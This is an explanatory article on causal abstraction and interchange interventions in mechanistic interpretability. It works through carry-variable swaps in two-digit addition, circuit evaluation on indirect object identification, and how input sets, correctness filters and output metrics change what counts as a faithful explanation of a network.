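# Causal abstraction and interchange interventions as a way to state precisely which behaviour is being explained

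## What causal abstraction requires an explanation to state

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model counts as a faithful description of a more complicated one. When researchers apply it to neural networks, the complicated model is the network and the simple model is a short algorithm a person can read. They usually test claims about how a network arrives at its outputs with an interchange intervention, in which they run the network on one input, replace an internal value with the value it takes on a different input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The theory and the test belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms people can understand.

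Claims about networks are often loose at first. For example, "the model does two-digit addition" could cover only prompts of the form "27 + 64 =", or also "What is the sum of 27 and 64?" and word problems. It also leaves open whether the answer must be the first thing the model writes or can come after a page of working, and whether the network adds column by column and carries or has memorised the sums. A claim like "it refuses harmful requests" is even looser. A researcher who gets correct sums on thirty prompts has learned something about those prompts, but if none of the sums requires carrying, as in 21 + 34, a network that ignores carrying would also pass.

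In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then tested it on pairs of sentences that differ in a single word, with one word more general than the other (such as "plants" and "flowers"). On pairs without a negation, BERT chose the right label 94.4% of the time. On pairs where "not" applied to the changed word, which reverses the direction of the inference, it scored 2.2%, far below the 50% that guessing would give. Apparently BERT treated the negated sentences as if the "not" weren't there. Anyone who had tested only the pairs without negation could have cited the 94.4% score as evidence that the model handles inferences from word meaning.

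Further training on negated examples raised that 2.2% to 90.0%, on words that BERT had not met under negation during training. Geiger and colleagues call this weak evidence about how BERT was getting the answers, because a model can pass a generalisation test without having any particular internal structure. Millière and Buckner (2024) make the same argument about language models in general in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. On a test that a person may pass by reasoning about what someone else believes, a model may get the same score by reproducing word patterns that go along with the right answers.

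Researchers often look inside a network by training a probe, a small classifier that tries to read information off the network's internal state, but a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples. With good enough equipment it might succeed, but the pond does nothing with the word. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) construct a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. To learn what a network uses, researchers have to change something inside it and see what happens to the output.

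### Two causal models and an alignment

Each layer of a neural network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, from earlier ones. A language model splits its text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or numbers such as 64, and computes a separate list of activations for each token at each layer. So "layer 15 at the token 64" specifies one site, a place in the network where a researcher can read or overwrite the activations.

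*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that fixes the variable's value given the values of the others. Input variables depend on no other variable, and no other variable depends on the output variables. The rest are intermediate variables. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a room that has two light bulbs and a window. The room is light if either bulb is on or daylight comes in. Removing the first bulb fixes its variable at "off" but doesn't change the rule for how the bulbs and daylight determine whether the room is light.

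A network already meets this definition. Its activations are the variables, and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine the mechanisms. This is the low-level model. It gives a complete causal account of the network's behaviour, but it consists of millions or billions of multiplications, so people learn little from reading it. Researchers can measure and overwrite any activation exactly, which they can't do with the variables in other complicated systems, such as the weather or an economy.

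The researcher writes the high-level model. For adding two two-digit numbers, an obvious candidate is the method children learn at school. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), also uses it. The inputs are the four digits of the two numbers. The only intermediate variable is the carry, which is 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more and 0 otherwise. The last digit of the answer is the last digit of the sum of the ones digits, and the rest of the answer is the sum of the tens digits plus the carry.

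The alignment connects the two models by assigning each high-level variable its own part of the network's activations and translating the activations in that part into values of the variable. It ignores any activations not assigned to a variable. For the carry, a researcher might pick layer 15 at the second number as the site. The translation can come from the network's own runs. On 27 + 64 the carry is 1, so whatever activations appear at the site on that input are translated as "carry 1". Geiger and colleagues point out that this fails if two inputs produce the same activations at the site but have different carries. The site then can't be where the network holds the carry, so the alignment fails before any activations are swapped. A site usually holds much more than one variable, so researchers often align the carry with only part of the activations there, using methods such as distributed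 alignment search to learn that part from data.

### Swapping the carry

An interchange intervention needs two inputs. The base input is the one that the model processes, and the source input is the one from which the researcher takes an internal value. Let the base be 27 + 64 and the source 18 + 11. In the high-level model, the swap works out like this:

| | Ones digits | Carry | Tens digits plus carry | Answer |
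|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 27 + 64 | 7 + 4 = 11 | 1 | 2 + 6 + 1 = 9 | 91 |
| Source, 18 + 11 | 8 + 1 = 9 | 0 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 29 |
| Base with the source's carry | 7 + 4 = 11 | 0 | 2 + 6 + 0 = 8 | 81 |

The 81 is the counterfactual label, the output that the high-level model predicts after the swap. To make the same swap in the network, the researcher runs it on 18 + 11 and saves the activations that the alignment assigns to the carry. They then run it on 27 + 64, replace the activations at the same site with the saved ones, and let the later layers run as usual. If the network now outputs 81, it agrees with the high-level model on this pair.

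Any other output counts against the explanation. If the network still gives 91, the swapped activations made no difference, so perhaps the carry is somewhere else or the network doesn't use one. An output of 29 would mean the swap brought over the source's whole answer, not just its carry. An output like 47 probably means the swap broke the computation.

The prediction of 81 is more informative because 81 is not the right answer to either sum. Millière and Buckner describe a more familiar use of the same technique, which many researchers call activation patching. They take a model processing "The capital of Germany is" and insert activations from "The capital of France is". If the model then outputs "Paris", the inserted activations contain something that matters to the answer, but that could be the country, the capital or the finished word "Paris", because all three would have the same effect.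 In the carry example, by contrast, the high-level model specifies one variable and predicts an answer that the network would not normally give to either input.

Researchers could also set the activations to zero or add noise to them. Mueller and colleagues give the usual argument for taking them from a second input instead, which is that the network then receives only values it produces in normal use.

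One agreement is still weak evidence. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) the condition for causal abstraction is an equation that has to hold for all base inputs *b* and all source inputs *s*. For the carry it reads:

*network's output on b, with the site set to its value on s = high-level model's output on b, with the carry set to its value on s*

In 2021 Geiger and colleagues used a network that adds three numbers to explain what such an equation would establish. Their hypothesis is that the network first adds *x* and *y* at some location and then adds *z*. With base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), the first sum becomes 9, so the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If the network's output matches the hypothesis's prediction for every pair of inputs, then every intervention on the first sum has an equivalent intervention at that location. The location then encodes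 *x* + *y*, and the network uses that value as the first sum. The activations there may still correlate with *z*, but the network does not use that correlation.

Checking every pair is usually too much work. There are 8,100 sums of two numbers from 10 to 99, so there are about 65.6 million ways to pick a base and a source. Researchers therefore tend to test a sample and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps where the network's output matches the causal model's.

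### Where the theory came from

Before causal abstraction was applied to neural networks, Rubenstein and colleagues asked when two causal models at different levels of detail describe the same system, such as a gas described by its molecules or by its temperature and pressure. They required that intervening on the detailed model and then translating the result give the same outcome as translating the intervention and applying it to the simple model. They called a simple model that passes this test an exact transformation of the detailed one. A model that treats total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease fails the test because the total combines a harmful and a protective kind, so two diets can raise it by the same amount with opposite effects on the heart. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, objected that the definition was too broad. It lets the researcher choose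 the translation of interventions separately from the translation of states, and well-chosen probabilities can hide differences between models. They proposed a series of stricter definitions. The one they expected to be most useful, constructive abstraction, divides low-level variables into groups and matches each group with one high-level variable.

Geiger and colleagues applied swaps to BERT in 2020. Their four-line algorithm had one intermediate variable, the relation between the two changed words, which the algorithm reverses if the sentence contains "not". When they swapped the activations that should hold this relation, BERT's outputs matched the algorithm on large subsets of the examples, though not on the whole dataset. A year later Geiger and colleagues tied the swaps to constructive abstraction and set out a three-stage procedure of writing a causal model, looking for an alignment,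 and testing it with interchange interventions. They tried it on a harder set of inferences, where a BERT-based model scored 88% and an LSTM, an older type of network, scored 46%. The BERT-based model, unlike the LSTM, partly realised the structure of the algorithm behind the dataset's labels. These earlier definitions needed a separate group of neurons for each variable, but in real networks a concept often spreads over neurons that also serve other concepts. In their general theory of 2025, Geiger and colleagues widened the notion of an intervention to cover such cases and added a graded version of abstraction for explanations that hold only approximately.

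### What to write down before the test

A researcher who wants to run the test on addition has to settle six things first.

1. The input set, meaning the inputs to which the explanation should apply. This could be every sum of two numbers from 10 to 99 in the form "27 + 64 =". Mueller and colleagues chose a wider set, with one-digit numbers and six ways of phrasing the question. They also dropped every example that the model got wrong, so their results don't cover its mistakes.

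2. The reading of the output, a rule that turns whatever the network produces into a value of the output variable. For addition it might be the first number after the equals sign. Geiger and colleagues work through a network with two output neurons, one for "true" and one for "false", and they take the neuron with the larger value as the answer.

3. The intermediate variables and their exact rules. "It carries the one" is not exact enough. The text of *MIB* sets the carry to 1 when the ones digits add up to more than 10, and on that rule 25 + 35 comes to 50. The condition has to be 10 or more.

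4. The alignment: which layer, which token, and which part of the activations there.

5. The choice of input pairs. The source 18 + 11 works well with the base 27 + 64 because their carries differ. The source 38 + 15 has the same carry as the base, so the high-level model predicts 91, and a swap that does nothing at all would pass. Mueller and colleagues go as far as to say that the source input largely defines the task.

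6. The agreement that counts as success. The researcher may ask for the whole number or only for the tens digit, and has to say what share of the swaps must come out right. The theory allows for a cut-off but does not supply one.

A researcher who leaves one of these open can adjust it after seeing the results until most explanations appear to fit. Once all six are fixed, "the model does two-digit addition" becomes something like the following. For every sum of two numbers from 10 to 99 in the form "27 + 64 =", the network computes whether the ones digits add up to 10 or more, stores the result in a certain part of its activations at layer 15 on the second number, and uses it to compute the tens digit. The evidence would be that at least 95% of swaps, half of them between inputs with different carries, make the network write the number the school method predicts.

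Real models may well fail a test like this. Mueller and colleagues looked for a carry variable in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's smaller Gemma 2 2B. Their best alignment of the carry in Llama gave the predicted answer in 65% of swaps, and the results for Gemma were at chance. The researchers suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a form that the benchmark's methods can't isolate.

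## Fixing the inputs and the outputs

A claim such as "the network carries the one" needs a list of the sums it covers and a rule for turning the network's output into an answer. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, define a task by its prompts, a rule that fixes the correct answer to each prompt, and a measure of success. For addition, arithmetic fixes the correct answers, so the researcher chooses only the prompts and the measure, and either choice can change the result of a test.

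### Which sums to include

Researchers usually generate prompts from a template, a sentence with slots that they fill from lists. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark that compares interpretability methods on English grammar, uses templates such as "The [noun] near the senators", which should continue with "is" if the noun is "author" and "are" if it is "authors". Its source tests had fewer than 50 items each, and filling the slots in new combinations produced 500 for each task.

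A template holds everything else in the sentence constant, but it also limits what the results cover. Mueller and colleagues therefore spread their roughly 75,000 addition and subtraction questions over six wordings.

The range of values also affects how often a carry occurs. Of the 8,100 sums of two numbers from 10 to 99, 3,645 (45%) need a carry, and 4,860 (60%) have three-digit answers. Keeping only answers below 100, so that all are the same length, would leave 3,240 sums and lower the share with a carry to 39%.

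### Dropping the sums that the network gets wrong

Many researchers then run the model on every prompt and drop the ones it gets wrong. Mueller and colleagues also dropped an example if the model failed on any source input paired with it.

Suppose a network loses the carry on 27 + 64 and answers 81 without any intervention. If the source is 18 + 11, the carry is 0 and the high-level model predicts 81 after the swap. The network still gives 81, which counts as a success even though the swap did nothing. If the source is 38 + 15, the carry is 1 and the prediction is 91. The network still gives 81, which counts against the explanation even though the network had already got the sum wrong. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, keep only correct predictions to separate failures of interpretation from failures at the task. In one of their experiments, a network that had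 learned to judge whether a logical formula was true was right on 99.7% of test inputs, so the filter removed almost nothing.

The filter removes many more pairs when the network is less accurate. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B got 96% of the additions right and Gemma 2 2B got 65%. If errors on the base and the source were independent, the filter would keep about 92% of Llama's pairs and 42% of Gemma's. The filter can also change the mix of sums. If a network fails mostly on sums with a carry, the filter will remove mostly those, which are the sums the explanation is about.

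After filtering, the behaviour being explained is how the network adds when it adds correctly. Mueller and colleagues leave the network's mistakes out of their benchmark but mention them as a possible extension.

Work on circuits illustrates how much this can leave out. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose as the part responsible for a particular task. They test it by replacing the activations everywhere else, for instance with averages over many prompts, and checking whether the output stays the same. One of the most studied tasks is indirect object identification, in which the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Attention heads are the components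 that move information from one token to another.

Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 such prompts, and it chose the wrong name on 884 of them. The 2022 circuit made the same choice as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. There were only two names to choose from, so the circuit gave the correct answer on the rest of the errors, doing better on those prompts than the model it was meant to explain. Overall agreement was still about 98.8% because the model made so few errors. Three circuits found by automated methods reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the errors.

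Most of these errors were not noise. When Zhang and colleagues restored 63 of the omitted pieces, each an attention head at a particular position, the circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors on fresh prompts, up from 14.2%. Agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points.

Part of the gap may arise because a model's wrong answers often have only a narrow margin over the alternatives, so a small disturbance can flip them. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that had equally narrow margins, the gap shrank in several multiple-choice settings but persisted in all their main comparisons on indirect object identification.

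Leaving the errors in doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues included Gemma's errors when they looked for a circuit, and on one set of science questions these made up 38.4% of the examples. A circuit with 1% of the connections reproduced 80.3% of Gemma's correct answers but only 54.4% of its errors.

A more basic limit is that the school method of addition never gets a sum wrong, so it can't predict that a network will answer 27 + 64 with 81. To explain that error, someone would have to write a high-level model that loses the carry on the same sums as the network. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for prompts that the network gets right and those it gets wrong. They couldn't do this for addition because the network made only seven errors on the public test set. For the carry, it seems reasonable to filter out the sums the network gets wrong, report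 how many were removed and how many of those had a carry, and make no claims about them.

### Reading the answer

At each step, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Researchers can turn these probabilities into an answer in several ways.

One way to check the output is to compare the exact answer string. The researcher lets the model write, taking the most likely token each time, and checks whether the text is "81". Another is to check only the most likely next token, which is quicker and works well if the whole answer is one token. Llama 3.1 8B has a single token for each number up to 999, but Gemma 2 splits numbers into digits. The first digit is enough to tell 91 from 81 for 27 + 64, but not to tell 125 from 115, the answers to 58 + 67 with and without the carry. A network that ignored the swap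 would still begin with the predicted "1".

Some ways of reading the output consider only tokens the researcher named in advance. Zhang and colleagues take the highest-scoring token among a set of candidates, which are the two names in indirect object identification and the numbers from 0 to 99 in subtraction. In Arora and colleagues' tasks the choice is between two types of continuation, such as "is" and "are", so guessing scores 50%. A candidate list for addition has to include totals that only a swap can produce. If the base is 90 + 99 and the swap brings in a carry of 1 from the source, the high-level model predicts 199, but no two numbers from 10 to 99 add up to 199.

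Other readings of the output give a score instead of an answer. The log-probability difference is the log-probability of 81 minus that of 91, and it is positive when the model gives 81 the higher probability. It equals the difference between the two logits, because converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from each. Mueller and colleagues use the logit difference to evaluate circuits and note that the choice of metric helps define the task.

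Arora and colleagues' log odds-ratio also takes account of what the model preferred before the swap:

*log odds-ratio = log [ (p(old answer) / p(new answer), before the swap) × (p(new answer) / p(old answer), after the swap) ]*

Zero means the swap did not change the balance between the two answers. In the grammar tasks, the new answer is the correct answer for the source input. For the carry, the new answer has to be the counterfactual label, 81, not the source's own answer, 29.

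Suppose a model gives these probabilities for the token after "27 + 64 =", before and after we swap in the carry from 18 + 11. The probabilities are invented.

| Next token | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 81 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| The | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| All others together | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The same run then gets different verdicts:

| Reading | Result | Verdict |
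|---|---|---|
| Exact answer string | Text begins with "The" | Failure |
| Most likely token | "The" | Failure |
| Most likely of 81 and 91 | 81 | Success |
| Log-probability difference | ln(0.30 / 0.25) = 0.18 | Success, if anything above 0 counts |
| Log odds-ratio | ln(90 × 1.2) = 4.7 | Large effect |

Comparing just 81 and 91 is legitimate, but it shows only which one the model is more likely to give if it gives either. It doesn't show that the swap has made the model more likely to start a sentence than to give a number.

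The log odds-ratio is more lenient still. If the swap had left 91 at 0.60 and raised 81 only to 0.20, it would be 3.4, even though the model would still answer 91. It is useful for comparing sites because it picks up partial effects, but a claim that the network computes its answer from the carry needs a measure based on the answer the model gives.

### When different inputs give a different finding

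Even with a fixed reading, the result can depend on which prompts the researcher picked. *Interpretability in the Wild* reports that GPT-2 small chose the wrong name 23% of the time when the prompt mentioned the recipient a second time, but only 0.4% of the time when the extra mention was of the giver.

Two years later, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested the 2022 circuit in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. Earlier work had mostly reported how well a circuit matched the model on average, but they looked for the prompts where it matched worst. They paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 others that supplied the replacement activations. For each of the million pairs, they computed the KL divergence between the model's output probabilities and the circuit's, which is 0 when the two are identical and grows the more they differ. The average was 5.15 and the worst case was 14.64.

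This was a harder test than the circuit had faced before. In the original data, the two prompts in a pair differed only in their names and had the same place and object. With that pairing, the average fell to 0.59, but the worst case was still 8.83. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the harder version because the place and object have no role in the published explanation, so changing them should do no harm.

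The circuit failed on ordinary prompts. In one, Brandon and Rachel have fun at the store and then "Rachel gave a basketball to" someone. The model's answer was "Brandon" and the circuit's was "Rachel". The circuit did especially badly with "kiss" and "necklace", and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso guessed that components outside it respond to romantic objects. The data contained only eight objects, so the circuit might also fail on untested ones. Zhang and colleagues found that the object can matter. In their extended circuit, replacing the information from the object word with information from "snack" restored the correct name on 107 of 137 errors. They could not tell which aspect of the object's meaning was responsible.

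At least one of the worst cases also depends on how the output is read. On the prompt "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the model's top answer was "Tiffany", while the circuit's top answer with one set of replacement activations was "them". The circuit ranked "Tiffany" third and "Sean" lower, so it agrees with the model if only the two names are compared.

Another circuit that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested did better. It completes sentences like "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year, and its top answer matched the model's in all ten of its worst cases.

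In indirect object identification, a wider range of inputs exposed a gap in the explanation. Changing the inputs can also make the same computation look different. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were. The model sees five words, then a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to produce the sixth. They drew the words from four frequency bands, plus a control that mixed them, and tested five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model and condition, they ran a circuit-finding algorithm three times on fresh data, producing 75 circuits.

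At first the bands seemed to use different circuits. In the four larger models, the circuits found on rarer words were larger. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words got 92.1% right on common words, while circuits found on common words got only 71.7% right on rarer ones. A researcher who saw only the 71.7% result could easily conclude that the model copies rare words differently.

Makou and colleagues' other tests point to a single mechanism. Connections that appeared in only one band's circuit improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Much of the variation came from the search itself. Even within one band, only 21% to 27% of the largest model's connections appeared in all three searches.

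To check that they would have noticed a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small networks to answer either by copying or from memory, depending on a cue. In these networks, the connections specific to one route did not help with the other.

They also ran interchange interventions between bands. In the models above 70 million parameters, the network gave the source's answer at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as within a band. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they replaced all the activations at the last token, at the late layer where the swap worked best. A finished answer would carry over from there no matter how the model had reached it.

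Accuracy also depended on how strict the test was. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a component in the circuit, including connections that the search discarded. When Makou and colleagues did this with the connections common to all five conditions, accuracy was 0.22 to 0.85 higher than when they kept only the selected connections.

On a second task, subject–verb agreement, circuits again transferred well between bands. But rarer words did not consistently give larger circuits on this task, and in four of the five models the common-word circuits transferred better.

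A correctness filter would have changed the input set in this experiment too. Pythia-70m copied the most common words correctly 67.0% of the time and the rarest 30.1%, so filtering would have left more than twice as many prompts with the most common words as with the rarest.

For addition, this is a reason to report separate scores for sums with and without a carry, and for answers below and above 100, alongside the overall score. If one group scores much worse, the researcher can narrow the claim to the sums where the explanation holds.

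### The input set and output reading for addition

To test the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, a researcher could take as the input set all 8,100 sums of two numbers from 10 to 99, in the form "27 + 64 =", and remove those the model gets wrong when nothing is swapped. The researcher would then report how many sums with a carry and how many without one were removed.

The output is the first whole number the model writes after the equals sign, decoded by taking the most likely token at each step. A space may come before the number, but if anything else does, the output is "no answer", which never matches a prediction. Any whole number can be an output, so a prediction of 199 can still be correct. Under this rule, the run in the table fails because the model starts with "The", even though 81 now ranks above 91.

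## Writing the high-level model

After fixing the input set and how to read the output, the researcher has to choose the intermediate variables, their values and their rules. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes a causal model as a graph in which the rule for each variable uses only the values of its parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it. The rules also determine the arrows, because in Geiger and colleagues' definition X is a parent of Y if changing X while holding every other variable constant can change Y.

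### The carry equations and their rivals

Call the digits of the first number *a* and *b* and those of the second number *c* and *d*. For 27 + 64, *a* is 2, *b* is 7, *c* is 6 and *d* is 4. The carry algorithm that Mueller and colleagues use then takes four lines:

*carry = 1 if b + d ≥ 10, otherwise 0*

*ones digit = (b + d) mod 10*

*remaining digits = a + c + carry*

*answer = 10 × remaining digits + ones digit*

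"Mod 10" means the remainder after dividing by 10. The remaining digits form a number from 2 to 19, which includes the hundreds digit if there is one. For example, 58 + 67 is 125, so the remaining digits form the number 12.

The ones digit has its own rule and does not depend on the carry. Swapping the carry can therefore only add 10 to the answer, subtract 10 or leave it alone:

*answer after the swap = base's answer + 10 × (source's carry − base's carry)*

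A network could also get every sum right without a carry. The simplest rival stores the whole sum as its one intermediate variable:

*sum = 10 × (a + c) + (b + d)*

*answer = sum*

Mueller and colleagues illustrate the carry swap with the base 17 + 25 and the source 30 + 47. The base has a carry and the source doesn't, so the carry model predicts that the output will change from 42 to 32. The whole-sum model predicts 77, because the swap replaces the base's sum with the source's.

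There are other candidates between these two. One model adds the ones digits, stores the result and uses it for both the ones digit and the carry. Another has the remaining digits as its intermediate variable. For the base 27 + 64 and the source 18 + 11, all four models make different predictions:

| Variable swapped | Value on the source | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Carry | 0 | 81 |
| Sum of the ones digits | 9 | 89 |
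| Remaining digits | 2 | 21 |
| Whole sum | 29 | 29 |

It pays to work out such a table before running anything, because some pairs of inputs can't tell the rivals apart. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and wrote seven models of how it might do so. Each has one intermediate variable, *P*, which holds one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the sum of all three. Three of the seven are:

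*P = X, answer = P + Y + Z*

*P = X + Y, answer = P + Z*

*P = X + Y + Z, answer = P*

In Geiger and colleagues' 2021 example, the base was (1, 2, 3), the source was (4, 5, 6), and the predicted output was 12 if the network adds *X* and *Y* first. The prediction is also 12 if it adds *Y* and *Z* first, or *X* and *Z*. With (4, 6, 9) as the source, the three predictions are 13, 16 and 15.

In Pîslar and colleagues' experiment, the model in which *P* holds the sum of all three numbers matched the network perfectly at every layer, including early layers where they could still find each number separately. They call this model trivial. It predicts that every swap will produce the source's answer. Because they searched the activations of all the tokens at once, a swap in an early layer could produce that answer by bringing over the source's three numbers, which later layers would then add. A perfect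 score at a given layer is therefore poor evidence that the network has added any of the numbers by that point.

More generally, Pîslar and colleagues argue that a model with no internal structure is faithful to any network that gets the answers right, but doesn't explain how the network gets them. The more structure a model has, the more ways it can be wrong. The carry model has more structure than the whole-sum model, so a researcher learns more when a network passes the carry model's test.

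### Why correct answers can't settle the algorithm

All four addition models get all 8,100 sums right, so testing them on ordinary sums cannot distinguish them. Pîslar and colleagues note that infinitely many algorithms solve any given task, because one can always add useless steps. For example, an algorithm could double the carry and then halve it before continuing.

High accuracy also doesn't make it safe to assume that a model uses the textbook method. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit additions right, but Mueller and colleagues found only weak signs of a carry in it.

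Li and colleagues have a logic task in which the alternatives are easier to see. The network reads six symbols, *t0* to *t5*, and has to combine three facts about them. The fact *o1* is true if *t2* and *t4* differ, *o2* is true if *t0* and *t5* differ, and *o3* is true if *t1* and *t3* are the same. Two formulas for the answer are:

*(o1 AND o2) OR o3*

*(o1 OR o3) AND (o2 OR o3)*

Both formulas are true when *o3* is true and reduce to *o1 AND o2* when *o3* is false, so they agree on all eight combinations of the three facts. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small only on inputs and answers, so a network using either formula would have done equally well.

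The formulas differ in their intermediate variables. The OR of *o1 AND o2* with *o3* needs one, *o1 AND o2*, while the other formula needs two, *o1 OR o3* and *o2 OR o3*. Take a base in which all three facts are false and a source in which *o1* and *o2* are true and *o3* is false. Without a swap, both formulas give False on the base and True on the source. Swapping one variable at a time gives:

| Variable swapped | Value on the source | Rest of the calculation on the base | Prediction |
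|---|---|---|---|
| *o1 AND o2* | True | True OR False | True |
| *o1 OR o3* | True | True AND False | False |
| *o2 OR o3* | True | False AND True | False |

If swapping the activations at some site changes the network's answer to True, the site can't hold *o1 OR o3* alone or *o2 OR o3* alone. It could still hold both, because swapping both gives the source's answer, which is True. A second pair, with *o3* true in the base and all three facts false in the source, tests for that possibility. Swapping *o1 AND o2* leaves the answer True because the base's *o3* is still true, while swapping both *o1 OR o3* and *o2 OR o3* makes it False.

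The eight combinations give 64 possible pairs of base and source, but swapping *o1 AND o2* leads to a different prediction from swapping *o1 OR o3* on only 20 of them. Swaps on those 20 pairs can distinguish between the two variables, and in Li and colleagues' network the evidence favoured *o1 AND o2*.

### How an alignment simplifies the network

So far the candidate models have come from arithmetic and logic. Geiger and colleagues also describe how to go from the network to the model. They prove that any alignment amounts to three operations performed in order. Marginalization removes variables and connects their parents directly to their children. Variable merge combines a group of variables into one. Value merge then treats several values of a variable as a single value.

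Their example is a small network that outputs the larger of two positive numbers, *x1* and *x2*. It uses the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0:

*y1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)*

*y2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)*

*y3 = ReLU(x1 + x2)*

*z = ½ × (y1 + y2 + y3)*

For the inputs 7 and 4, *y1* is 3, *y2* is 0, *y3* is 11 and the output *z* is 7. This works for any two positive numbers because their sum plus the difference between them is twice the larger one.

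Marginalization removes *y3*, so the output now depends directly on the inputs, as *z = ½ × (y1 + y2 + x1 + x2)*. Variable merge joins *y1* and *y2* into one variable whose value is a pair of numbers, here (3, 0). Value merge reduces that pair to 1 if *y1* is above 0 and to 0 otherwise. (Geiger and colleagues print the condition as *y1* ≥ 0, which a ReLU output always meets.) The output is then *x1* if the variable is 1 and *x2* if it is 0. The result is a readable algorithm that compares the two numbers and picks the larger.

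This algorithm gives the same output as the network on every input, and Geiger and colleagues present it as an abstraction of the network. But it fails when the comparison is swapped between inputs. Take 7 and 4 as the base and 9 and 1 as the source. *x1* is larger in both, so the algorithm predicts that the output will stay at 7. In the network, the swap sets *y1* to 8 and *y2* to 0, and the output is ½ × (8 + 0 + 7 + 4) = 9.5. The network uses the size of the difference as well as its direction, and the value merge discarded the size. The model one step earlier, which still has the pair of numbers, correctly predicts 9.5.

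The proof that alignments break down into these operations is unaffected, because it doesn't guarantee that the resulting model is faithful. Researchers have to test that separately.

In another of Geiger and colleagues' examples, all three operations succeed. A network receives two pairs of shapes and outputs True if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. The network has 8 input neurons, 24 hidden neurons and 2 output neurons, with weights set by hand to carry out this algorithm. Four hidden neurons correspond to the check on the first pair and four to the check on the second. Marginalization removes the other 16. Variable merge turns each group of four into one variable, and value merge reduces each group's activations to True or False. Each of the four places can hold any of three shapes, so there are 81 inputs and 6,561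 combinations of base and source for each check. Geiger and colleagues' code confirms that the network and the algorithm agree on all of them.

For the carry, marginalization drops every activation the alignment doesn't use, which is nearly all of them. Variable merge combines the chosen activations at layer 15 into a single variable, and value merge groups that variable's many possible values into two, "carry 0" and "carry 1".

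### How fine the values should be

How many values to merge is a choice of grain, which philosophers of causation have long debated. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. It is misleading to say that the bird pecked because the target was crimson, since this suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one. "Red" gives the right contrast, while "coloured" is too coarse because it suggests that the bird would have pecked at a blue target as well.

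In 27 + 64, the ones digits add up to 11. Saying that the remaining digits of the answer came to 9 *because* the ones digits made 11 is too specific, like "crimson", since they would also have come to 9 if the ones digits had made 12 or 17. The sum of two ones digits has 19 possible values, from 0 to 18, but it affects the remaining digits only by whether it reaches 10, so a variable with two values is enough.

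Swaps alone won't always settle that choice. Suppose a researcher keeps all 19 values but computes the ones digit directly from *b* and *d*, using the 19 values only for the other digits. Swapping in the 9 from 18 + 11 then gives 81, just as swapping the carry does, and the two models also agree on every other pair. The model with 19 values requires more of the alignment, because the activations at the site must differ whenever the sums of the ones digits differ, but those differences add nothing to the explanation if the network doesn't use them.

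But the network might take its ones digit from the same stored value. The swap would then give 89, and a two-valued carry would be too coarse to describe what the site holds. So the right level of detail depends on how the network uses the value, and we can't work it out in advance from the arithmetic.

If the values are much too coarse, the researcher can't write the next rule. Geiger and colleagues give a minimal example in which *X* is 0 or 1 and *Y* equals *X* + 2. If someone merges the two values of *X*, the simplified model can't determine whether *Y* is 2 or 3. The same problem would arise in a model of addition if the intermediate variable recorded only whether the first number's ones digit is 5 or more. It would have the same value for 27 + 64 and 27 + 61, but only 27 + 64 has a carry.

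### What the finished model claims

If the carry model is correct, then with 27 + 64 as the base, swapping in any of the 4,455 sources without a carry must change the answer to 81, whatever their digits, and swapping in any of the 3,645 with a carry must leave it at 91. If the source 18 + 11 gives 81 but the source 40 + 52 gives 82, the swap transfers something besides the carry.

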